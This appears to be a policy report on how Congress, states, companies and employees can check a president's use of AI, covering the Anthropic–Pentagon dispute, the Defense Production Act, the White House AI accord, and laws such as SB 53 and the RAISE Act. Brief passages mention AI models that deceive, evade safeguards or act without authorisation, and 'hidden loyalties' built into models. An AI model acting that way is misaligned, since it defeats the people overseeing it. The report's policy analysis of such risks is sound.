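Under the same memo, agencies may not use AI for unlawful surveillance or to censor speech. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismisses this as lip service. The memo's last section gives that view some support, because it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court if an agency breaks these rules, even though a company can lose its contracts for breaking the president's policy.

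The government could also try to compel a company under the Defense Production Act. Hegseth never carried out his February threat to use it on Anthropic, so no court has decided how far it applies to AI models. Rozenshtein separates two demands that the threat could have covered:

- Supplying Claude without the contract restrictions. The government would say this is the same product on different terms. Anthropic would say the restrictions are part of what it sells. Regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its usual terms, but the Commerce Department can override both exceptions.
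- Retraining Claude to remove its safeguards. That looks much more like demanding a new product, which the Act doesn't clearly allow. It might also violate the First Amendment if courts treat a company's training decisions as a form of expression.

The nearest precedent for forced retraining is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request. But the FBI relied on a general procedural law, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly lets the president compel companies, so the government would start from a stronger position against Anthropic. A company that received an order would probably obey it under protest and ask a judge to suspend it within days. The government never issued an order to redesign Claude's safeguards, but Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, called the threat of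 one probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history.

It is uncertain whether this power outlasted the Act's September expiry date. A House bill proposed extending the Act for five more years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Some officials seem to have thought the power was still usable in November, when they reportedly considered using it for a purpose unrelated to production.

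Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use, after reports about his private life raised security concerns. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chair said the board "does not intend" to bring him back. On Sunday 22 November Trump posted that he hoped Nvidia would reinstate Huang, and the board voted unanimously to do so the next day. The Washington Post later reported that Hegseth and his deputy had considered using the Defense Production Act to pressure the board. The Act doesn't let a president choose a company's chief executive, but an official told The Washington Post that it could be used to push Nvidia into less profitable military work, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*. A Pentagon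 official denied that anyone had proposed this.

The board may have wanted Huang back anyway once Vice President JD Vance had helped assure the directors that he wasn't a security risk. But they changed their minds within days, and the government never had to issue an order that Nvidia could challenge. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump welcomed the decision and, in the same statement, told Nvidia to keep investigating its own compliance with export controls.

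Export licences had already given the president leverage over chip companies. In August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for permission to make them. The same month, the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, two weeks after Trump demanded that its chief executive resign. The government promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. A stake can give taxpayers a share of the profits from public subsidies, but it also gives the president another reason to get involved in the company's decisions.

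AI developers are exposed to this kind of pressure too, since they need chips, power and land for data centres. They often need federal permits to build in the United States and export licences to install American chips abroad. An agency can hurt a developer just by taking longer to decide on an application, because a few months matter in the AI race.

### Early access and the White House accord

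Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, national security agencies use classified tests to decide which new models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before release, and "trusted partners" chosen by the government may also get early access. The aim is to find and fix software weaknesses before criminals can use the models to exploit them. According to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, the scheme is voluntary, and the government can't require a licence or veto a release.

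Formally, a developer can refuse. WilmerHale expects that voluntary provisions like these may later appear in procurement standards and contracts, which would leave developers that want federal business with less choice. The order also gives the executive branch a month of access to models that can find and attack weaknesses in other people's computers. This is useful for defence, but it is also a mild form of the exclusive access that worries people who study AI-enabled coups.

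OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, after a series of serious safety failures at AI companies. Basu reports that the one-page accord asks for four layers of checks, including outside reviews and independent board-level supervision. Dario Amodei called it "a start".

In October the president's new AI task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates for four of the accord's goals. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord is still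 nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*).

Outside auditors could be valuable, especially if they look for hidden loyalties in a model. But the accord makes companies more dependent on the White House than an ordinary safety law would. A statute would set out what a company has to do, and the company could argue in court that it had complied. Under the accord, the president's task force judges whether a company has taken enough responsibility, and the company's only real defence is to stay on good terms with the task force. The early-access order creates less dependence, at least while companies can refuse without consequences.

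### Owners and staff

Ordinary investors can't force Anthropic to accept a military contract for the sake of profit, because of how the company divides voting power. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share held through a company belonging to Anthropic's seven founders carries 50.1% of the vote, according to its October 2026 filing to go public.

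OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 so that a nonprofit foundation appoints the board of its operating company. OpenAI promised the attorneys general of Delaware and California that directors would put its mission ahead of profit in decisions about safety and security. xAI belongs to SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls and which earns a great deal from federal rocket contracts.

These structures were built to resist investors and do little against a president, who can cancel a contract or delay a licence no matter who owns the shares. Concentrated control may help a company hold out if its founders are stubborn, but it also means the White House has to win over or frighten only a few people.

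Employees once had more influence. In 2018 thousands of Google staff signed a petition against Project Maven, some resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In April 2026 more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter against the new Pentagon deal, according to *Google's Gemini AI cleared for classified Pentagon operations*. Google signed the deal anyway and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

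Current and former employees told Nolan what had changed. After Maven, Google shut down many of the internal mailing lists that staff had used to organise. Layoffs have made people more nervous about their jobs. Some staff didn't know about the Pentagon deal because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating one. A Google DeepMind researcher added that as AI reduces the number of employees, it gets harder to mount a protest that management has to take seriously.

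Protest did get a result at OpenAI. Its deal led to dissent among staff, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation. Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted that the deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and the company added the clause on surveillance with purchased data two days after announcing it. Because customers protested too, the change wasn't due to staff alone. Forethought still thinks that AI researchers have a lot of bargaining power, given what companies pay them. It suggests that they pledge individually not to work on certain uses, which would also avoid the antitrust problem that companies face.

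### Should companies have a say?

Many people who distrust this president also dislike AI companies setting limits on the armed forces. As Thayer points out, company bosses don't answer to voters, and a company's principles may also change with the market or a new owner. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argues that commanders in a chain that runs up to the president should be responsible for how the military uses AI, and notes that experts from both parties have long said so. A company that could switch off an army's AI during a crisis would also have power that no private firm should have.

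That last point is a good argument against secret or remote controls, but it hardly applies to a company that openly declines to sell. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, points out that American businesses are supposed to be able to set terms for their own products. It also thinks such terms are unlikely to restrain a government for long, and the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic's rivals support that view.

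The case against company limits also assumes that someone else has set proper ones. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes that the June memo leaves open whether the lab, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful. He wants Congress to decide, and so does Rozenshtein, who thinks Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had already passed rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Until Congress acts, a company that gives up its own limits is mostly relying on the executive's reading of the law.

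## What Congress can do, and what it has done

Congress could settle much of the argument between the Pentagon and its AI suppliers with one statute. If the law banned the military from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, a contract for "all lawful uses" would not permit that use, whichever company supplied the model. Congress can also refuse money, demand documents, reject nominees and order audits. Republicans have controlled both houses and the White House since January 2025, and Congress has rarely used these powers since then to limit the president's use of AI. Most of what it has done is in the annual defence bill.

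### The arithmetic of a veto

Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators when all members vote. A president therefore needs the support of only 146 representatives or 34 senators to block a new limit on presidential power. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate.

It is therefore much easier for Congress to give the president power than to take it back. The Congressional Research Service notes that Justice Gorsuch made this point in Slaughter. Congress once got around this problem by writing laws that let it cancel executive decisions without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court struck down such provisions in 1983. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency on the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him.

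Congress overrode only one of the ten vetoes of Trump's first term, and that was on a defence bill.

### Money, and money withheld

Congress can use a spending bill to bar an agency from spending money on a particular purpose. It did this in 2003 to Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that aimed to search government and commercial records for signs of terrorism. But a classified part of the law let some of the work continue for foreign intelligence, and journalists later reported that several of the tools had moved to the National Security Agency.

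A similar ban would be harder to write for a general-purpose AI model, because no separate line in the budget pays for each new use. Congress could refuse to pass the whole budget, but few members want to hold up that much spending over software. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends more than $1 trillion, which includes soldiers' pay.

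Congress has also been giving up chances to set conditions. The committee notes that in fiscal 2025 the military ran on stopgap funding for a full year for the first time. Stopgap funding mostly continues the previous year's programmes. In July 2025 Congress approved roughly $150 billion for defence and $170 billion for immigration enforcement outside the annual bills, much of it available until 2029.

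The president has refused to spend money that Congress had approved. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a president propose cancelling funds and withhold them for 45 days while Congress considers the request. If Congress does nothing, the president must release the money. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the administration had broken this law by withholding money for electric vehicle chargers, preschools and medical research, among other things.

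That August, Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before the 45 days ran out. GAO considers this tactic illegal. In September the Supreme Court let the administration withhold about $4 billion while a lawsuit by aid groups continued, partly because it thought the 1974 law probably prevented them from suing. GAO's head can sue under that law, but in the law's first 50 years GAO sued only once, in 1975, and dropped the case after the government released the money.

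A president who can withhold money can weaken the offices that oversee the executive branch. In October 2025, the White House budget office withheld funds from the council that supports inspectors general, then released some of the money after two senior Republican senators objected.

### AI in the defence act for fiscal 2026

The National Defense Authorization Act sets military policy, while separate bills supply most of the money. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so members use it to carry proposals that would never get a vote alone. The act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, has nearly two dozen AI provisions, by the count of Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the research group LawAI. Many of them aim to speed up the use of AI. Three could help Congress to oversee it:

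- The Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days when it waives its review of an autonomous weapon. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, though the Pentagon can add a classified annex.
- A Pentagon team must write a standard way to assess AI models by June 2027 and use it on all "major" systems by January 2028.
- Senior officials must form a committee on advanced AI and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, including on safeguards against misuse.

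The waiver rule is the most useful because it produces a document about a particular weapon. But the committees may learn of a waiver only after soldiers have used the weapon, and Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon doesn't have to tell the committees if it extends a waiver.

The assessment rule has a more serious gap, because a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A model that helps 40 officers choose targets would not qualify. The timetable is also slow, given that companies release new models many times a year. Congress gave the senior officials' committee no staff or budget of its own, and at the end of June, three months after the deadline for creating it, there was no public sign that it existed. The Pentagon did not have to announce it, so it may have been meeting quietly.

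The same act requires the intelligence agencies to develop policies for testing AI in common uses, with "lawfulness" among the qualities to test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Congress left the agencies to decide what a model has to do to pass.

### Bills since the Anthropic dispute

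After the Pentagon punished Anthropic in February 2026, several Democrats introduced bills on military AI. The most successful came from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. In June the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee put most of it into the committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports. The draft also includes substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

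The Senate draft would turn the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons into law. It would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and make it more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the system record the data and logic it used to select targets. The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. A president could still field autonomous weapons in large numbers, and the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft doesn't address the existing power to waive reviews, so it's unclear whether that power would survive.

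The House Armed Services Committee proposed less in its draft, which would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy with procedures to identify the commander responsible for each use of force. The draft would also create a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying new models quickly.

By mid-October, the full House had passed its 2027 defense authorization bill, while the Senate's was still a committee draft (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A new text dated 8 December, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), includes the annual intelligence bill. As of that date, neither it nor any of the separate Democratic bills had become law.

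Congress has made less progress on limiting AI in domestic surveillance than in weapons. The Arms Control Association found the Senate draft less specific on surveillance than the competing proposals by Democratic senators. One likely reason is that a weapons rule mostly affects the Pentagon, while a rule on purchased data would also affect the FBI and immigration enforcement, which the armed services committees don't oversee. The Anthropic dispute and the expiry of section 702 both gave Congress reason to act on surveillance in 2026, but by early December it had passed no new limits.

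Other bills address dangers from the models themselves. In October, senators from both parties proposed that the Pentagon write new reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). S. 4656, another bill before Congress, covers models that deceive, evade safeguards or act without authorisation. These are real dangers, but they do not include a model compiling a list of the president's critics when instructed to.

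The same is true of the main federal AI bill, the FRONTIER Act. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July with Democratic support, taking it from a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, hire independent auditors and report serious incidents (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would also replace differing state rules with uniform national standards. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any that don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January will have to start again.

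A stronger bill could even add to the president's power. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects the next Congress to pass one that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. That could make the models safer, but after Slaughter, the president could probably dismiss the heads of whichever agency gave the approval. A company that had refused a White House request would then need that agency's permission to release its next model. Congress could reduce this danger by setting clear approval criteria and a deadline for each decision, and by letting companies appeal quickly to a court.

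### Subpoenas and nominees

Committees get information about the executive branch mainly by asking departments for it, and most departments answer most questions. When a department refuses, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. The majority controls subpoenas, so members of the minority can only make requests that recipients are free to decline. But Covington's *Today's Press Release Could Be Tomorrow's Subpoena* (2026) warned companies in May that a new majority could turn those requests into subpoenas.

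If an official ignores a subpoena, the House or Senate can vote to hold them in contempt and refer the case for prosecution. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it has declined to prosecute attorneys general whom the House held in contempt under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. *The Midterm Elections Are Coming* (2026), a guide for clients by the law firm Arnold & Porter, says Trump's Justice Department may be less likely to act on a referral from a Democratic chair. Congress can also arrest people itself, but it last used that power in the 1930s.

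The other option is a civil lawsuit. In April 2019 a House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel. He testified behind closed doors in June 2021, after Trump had left office. A delay like that would make testimony about an AI system almost useless for stopping it, because the agency would probably have replaced the model several times.

A committee may have more success subpoenaing the company that supplied the model. OpenAI has published only part of its Pentagon contract, and a chair could demand the rest. Companies can't claim executive privilege for themselves, and they usually want to avoid a public fight with Congress. Morgan Lewis expects, in *US Congressional Investigations Ahead of the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026), that under divided government, committees may use AI hearings to examine companies' dealings with the administration. The government could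 still object that the documents are classified, and a company that keeps no record of how officials use its model would have little to hand over about that use.

The Senate can enforce its power over nominees without a court. For example, it can refuse to confirm a nominee to head the National Security Agency who won't publicly promise to stop the agency from buying Americans' location data. The promise wouldn't be legally binding, but breaking it would be politically damaging. In 2025, however, Senate Republicans reduced scrutiny of individual nominees by changing the rules so that they could confirm lower-level nominees in groups. In October they approved 107 with one vote. A president facing a hostile Senate can also fill many posts with acting officials for months.

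### Does oversight follow party interest?

Political scientists have found some support for the common criticism that members of Congress investigate a president only when the other party holds the White House. Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler's *Investigating the President* (2016), which covers more than a century of hearings, found that the House investigates much more under divided government, with a weaker pattern in the Senate. David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) found that major investigations of the executive between 1946 and 1990 were about as common when one party controlled both branches as when control was divided, but the parties were less disciplined then.

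The Republican majority in Congress conducted extensive oversight in 2025 to prepare legislation, look into suspected wrongdoing and promote the party's priorities, according to K&L Gates' *Congressional Investigations* (2026). Reed Smith's *Congressional oversight is becoming a boardroom issue* reports that committees extended their attention beyond government agencies to companies, universities and nonprofits. A count of hearings would therefore overstate how much this Congress has checked the president.

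Republicans sometimes acted against the administration's wishes. In November 2025 the House voted 427–1 to release the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, after Trump had opposed the release for months. The defence act for fiscal 2026 withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon gave congressional committees unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon.

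Party pressure was still strong. After the January 2026 raid on Nicolás Maduro, five Republican senators joined Democrats to advance a resolution against further military action in Venezuela without Congress's approval. Trump publicly attacked the five. Two of them changed their minds, and six days later Vice President Vance cast the deciding vote to block the resolution.

Members of the president's party often follow party interest, but they sometimes resist when voters are angry or the Pentagon has ignored their own committee. A secret surveillance model is unlikely to provoke such resistance, because voters won't know about it and the committee may not know what to ask for.

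### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both houses in November 2026. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from Republicans, according to an Associated Press count cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). The day after the election, Hashim thought they might have 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. Even on those generous early figures, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. The House could impeach an official with Democratic votes alone, but removing the official would also take two thirds of the Senate.

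From January, Democratic chairs will decide which hearings to hold and whom to subpoena. Their party will control the Senate's votes on nominees and write the first drafts of the defence and spending bills. These powers let Democrats bargain with Trump despite his veto. If they put limits on domestic surveillance into next year's defence bill, he would have to accept the limits, negotiate or veto a bill that many Republicans want.

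Trump will still command the executive branch and control most classified information. The Justice Department will still decide whether to prosecute officials who defy Congress, and agencies will keep the money they received in 2025. Hashim thinks Trump might now sign a strong AI law because he hates losing and AI companies have softened their opposition. That is possible, but he has much more reason to sign a law restricting AI companies than one restricting himself.

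Democrats may also have other priorities. Haven (2026) warns in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures* that both parties have a long record of giving in to the technology industry. Voters worried about data centres will reward members for hearings on electricity costs, but few will reward them for a closed session on how an intelligence agency tests its models. A Democratic chair who expects a Democratic president in 2029 may also not want to limit that president's powers too tightly.

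### Logs, audits, whistleblowers and technical staff

Several proposals would give Congress better information without banning any use of AI. If Congress made logs of AI use federal records, as Forethought proposes, agencies generally couldn't destroy them without approval from the National Archives. That would preserve evidence even if no one yet suspected wrongdoing. But the president can dismiss the head of the National Archives, as Trump did in February 2025, and officials can avoid government systems. In March 2025, Hegseth and other senior officials discussed an attack on Yemen over Signal, a private messaging app, with some messages set to delete automatically.

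A logging law would therefore work better if someone outside the department could detect tampering. Agencies could send GAO a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the logs later. GAO wouldn't need to hold the secret logs, which would be valuable to a foreign spy.

Forethought also proposes that software report suspicious uses to a congressional committee, but the committee could receive too many false alarms to check. If agencies made ten million requests a day and the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand, the committee would receive 10,000 false reports daily. Other AI systems could sort them, but then Congress would need its own trustworthy AI. It would be more practical to start by flagging only a few dangerous uses, such as searches for information about judges, journalists and members of Congress.

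Forethought also wants GAO to have more capacity to audit AI in national security. Funding is part of the problem. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget roughly in half, though Congress eventually kept it level. Limited access to records is a bigger problem. GAO can sue for records an agency refuses to provide, but not if the president has designated the activity as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Congress could narrow that exception, or at least require the president to tell the intelligence committees each time he uses it. The president also chooses GAO's head, with the Senate's consent, although only Congress can remove that person.

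Whistleblowers can tell Congress about things that never appear in a log. Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee must normally first take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to Congress. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president, even though the inspector general had found it credible and urgent.

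Letting employees go straight to cleared members and staff of the intelligence committees would avoid that delay. Presidents of both parties have objected that the Constitution gives them control over secrets. The worry about leaks is legitimate, but these committees already receive highly classified information. A new law would also need to let employees challenge retaliation outside their agency. But the protection would become less useful as AI replaced the employees who might come forward, and Congress would have to rely more on logs.

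Congress also needs people who can understand the answers officials give. Until 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment employed scientists and engineers to advise members, at a cost of about $20 million a year. Forethought suggests bringing it back and placing more technical experts in congressional offices. The law lets a president limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight congressional leaders, who may have no technical adviser with them when officials explain what an AI system did.

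Hiring experts is the easiest of these reforms, because each house controls its own committee staff and can hire them without the president's signature. The new chairs will soon have work for these experts, because the Pentagon's report on advanced AI is due four weeks after the chairs take over.

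## What the states can do

State governments can act on AI without the president's signature. They can pass laws that bind AI companies, and they command their own police, run elections, and hold records on nearly everyone who drives, votes or receives public benefits. But they have almost no authority over what a federal agency does with a model it already has. A state can't order the FBI to switch off an AI system, for example, though it can make some abuses harder by refusing to supply personnel or data.

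### Where state power stops

If DHS wanted to identify people in photographs of a Chicago protest, it might seek Illinois's driver's license photos, which cover most adults in the state.

The federal government can't order Illinois officials to run the search. In Printz v. United States (1997), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Congress couldn't make local sheriffs carry out background checks on people buying handguns. State officials can still volunteer, and many do. The Court left open whether Congress can require states to hand over information. AI makes that question more important, because an agency with a good face-matching model can run the search itself once it has Illinois's photos.

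If DHS gets the photos, Illinois can't stop it from searching them, because states may not regulate federal operations. In Johnson v. Maryland (1920), the Supreme Court threw out Maryland's conviction of a Post Office driver who had no state driving licence. By the same reasoning, Illinois couldn't make a federal analyst get a state permit to use a face-matching model. California tested this rule with a 2025 law that banned police from wearing masks. In February 2026 a judge blocked the ban for federal agents because it exempted state police, and in April an appeals court blocked a companion law that required officers to show identification. A state can prosecute a federal officer for an ordinary crime such as assault, but the officer is immune if federal law authorised the act and the officer did no more than was necessary.

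Preemption, the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law, limits what states can demand of companies and private citizens. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona law that made it a state crime for immigrants to go without their federal registration papers, because Congress had already set rules on registration. Congress could displace state AI laws in the same way. The president can't do it alone, because an executive order can override state law only if a statute authorizes it.

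States also frequently sue the federal government. Colorado's attorney general had filed or joined 80 lawsuits against the administration by September 2026, according to the office's *Defending Colorado*. States have full-time lawyers and can often prove a concrete loss, such as a cancelled grant. But they have no better way than anyone else to find out about a secret surveillance model.

States have much more power over AI companies. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under their laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests (Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*). The same laws could apply to a company that promised not to help with mass surveillance but secretly helped anyway, if a state could get the evidence.

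### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Two states have passed laws aimed specifically at frontier AI developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It followed a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). SB 53 covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. It would not cover a company that built an equally capable model with less computing.

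Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. Roughly every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks they have found in their internal use of their models. Developers have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

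New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same size thresholds as SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The public can also report incidents, but only the attorney general can enforce the law (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*).

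These laws would be most useful against a plot inside an AI company. An executive who wanted to build a hidden loyalty into an unreleased model would have to omit it from the risk summaries or lie in them, and lying would itself be an offence. An employee who noticed could report it to the state attorney general, who doesn't answer to the president.

They would do much less about misuse by the government. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, so a secret list of the president's critics wouldn't count. The definition also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". The law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and companies can redact what they publish to protect national security. California had good reason to avoid a fight with the Pentagon that it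 would probably have lost, but as a result the law barely covers the customer most able to misuse a model.

The public won't see most of what companies report either. California's *SB 53* exempts incident reports, internal risk assessments and employees' complaints from public records requests. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the whistleblower protections cover employees but not contractors, although AI companies often use contractors to test their models for dangerous abilities.

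Neither law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, so the only delay they impose comes from the documentation they require. Illinois legislators went further in 2026 and sent their governor a bill that would require developers to hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own safety policies. The bill passed almost unanimously, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

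### Washington's attempt to displace state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed (Ropes & Gray, *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push*, 2026). Republican governors and state legislators had also opposed the ban, many because they wanted to protect children from chatbots.

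Trump then tried to do part of the job himself. His order of 11 December 2025, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), told several agencies to act against state AI laws:

- The Justice Department had to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws and make the states that passed them ineligible for some federal broadband money, as far as the law allows.
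- The FTC had to explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that require a model to alter "truthful outputs".
- All agencies had to consider whether states should give up enforcing such laws in return for discretionary grants.

The order also called for legislation to preempt conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. Those exceptions apply only to the White House's request to Congress and don't stop the task force from suing over laws in those areas.

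Three of these tasks were due by 11 March, and the agencies missed the deadline for all three, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). Meanwhile, White House officials were calling legislators in Republican states to get AI bills changed, which may have achieved more than the formal steps.

In April the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, the only state law named in the order (Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026)). Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until a judge had ruled on whether to block it (Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). The state has since revised the law, but the lawsuit wasn't the only reason, because Colorado's governor had doubts about the law from the start. In August the department supported xAI again, against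 a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)). Neither case concerns SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

If the task force challenges those laws for burdening interstate commerce, it will have to contend with a 2023 Supreme Court decision that let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. States can't discriminate against outside businesses, but they can usually set conditions on what companies sell within their borders.

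In a proposed policy statement published in July, the FTC argued that a company deceives consumers if it secretly distorts its model's answers for ideological reasons, and that federal law overrides state laws requiring such distortion to the extent that the two conflict. The FTC (2026) announced that the commission had approved the statement 2–0. The digital rights group EFF (2026) objected that the FTC can't preempt state laws that Congress has left in place. It also warned that the vague wording would let officials put improper pressure on AI developers. That pressure seems a more serious danger to a company than to a state, since the president can now dismiss any FTC commissioner who declines to bring a case.

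The broadband condition was still unsettled a year after drafts of the order first circulated. In June the official in charge told Congress there was "no final decision" on linking the money to state AI laws. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, argued that Congress had never made the funding depend on AI policy (Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026)). In September NTIA put off guidance on most uses of the remaining $21 billion, probably for months (Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026)).

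A dispute over internet regulation suggests how such a condition might work. According to *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026), California could receive $1.42 billion for broadband only on terms that would stop it enforcing its internet rules for 14 years. In November the state took the money and said it would still stand by its net neutrality law (Johnson, 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). A large, rich state can take that risk more easily than a small one.

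The order doesn't seem to have discouraged state legislators, who introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. A federal statute is a much bigger threat to state laws than the order. A draft House bill in June would have barred states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

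Anthropic has also asked Congress to override some state laws. In October Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating there. After safety advocates criticised it, Anthropic said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The wording matters because a broad clause could remove states' incident reports and whistleblower protections, while one that displaced only state testing standards would leave them in place.

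Another part of Anthropic's bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress, and under this rule a block could well come too late to stop a dangerous model. But the rule would make it harder for a president to hold up a model to punish the company that made it.

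### Who commands the National Guard

Each state has a National Guard of part-time soldiers who normally serve under the governor, but the president can take control of them in some circumstances. In June 2025 Trump took command of about 4,000 California Guard troops over Governor Newsom's objection and sent them to Los Angeles, along with 700 marines, after protests against immigration raids.

The president relied on a law that covers invasions, rebellions and cases in which he is "unable with the regular forces" to carry out federal law. A judge ruled against him within days, but an appeals court suspended that order, saying judges owed the president great deference. In September, after a trial, the same judge found that the troops had also broken the Posse Comitatus Act by doing police work. The appeals court put that ruling on hold too.

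Trump did worse in Oregon, where Judge Karin Immergut, whom he had appointed, blocked him in October from using the state's Guard in Portland. She found that his description of the city was "simply untethered to the facts". The next day she blocked the administration from sending California's troops instead.

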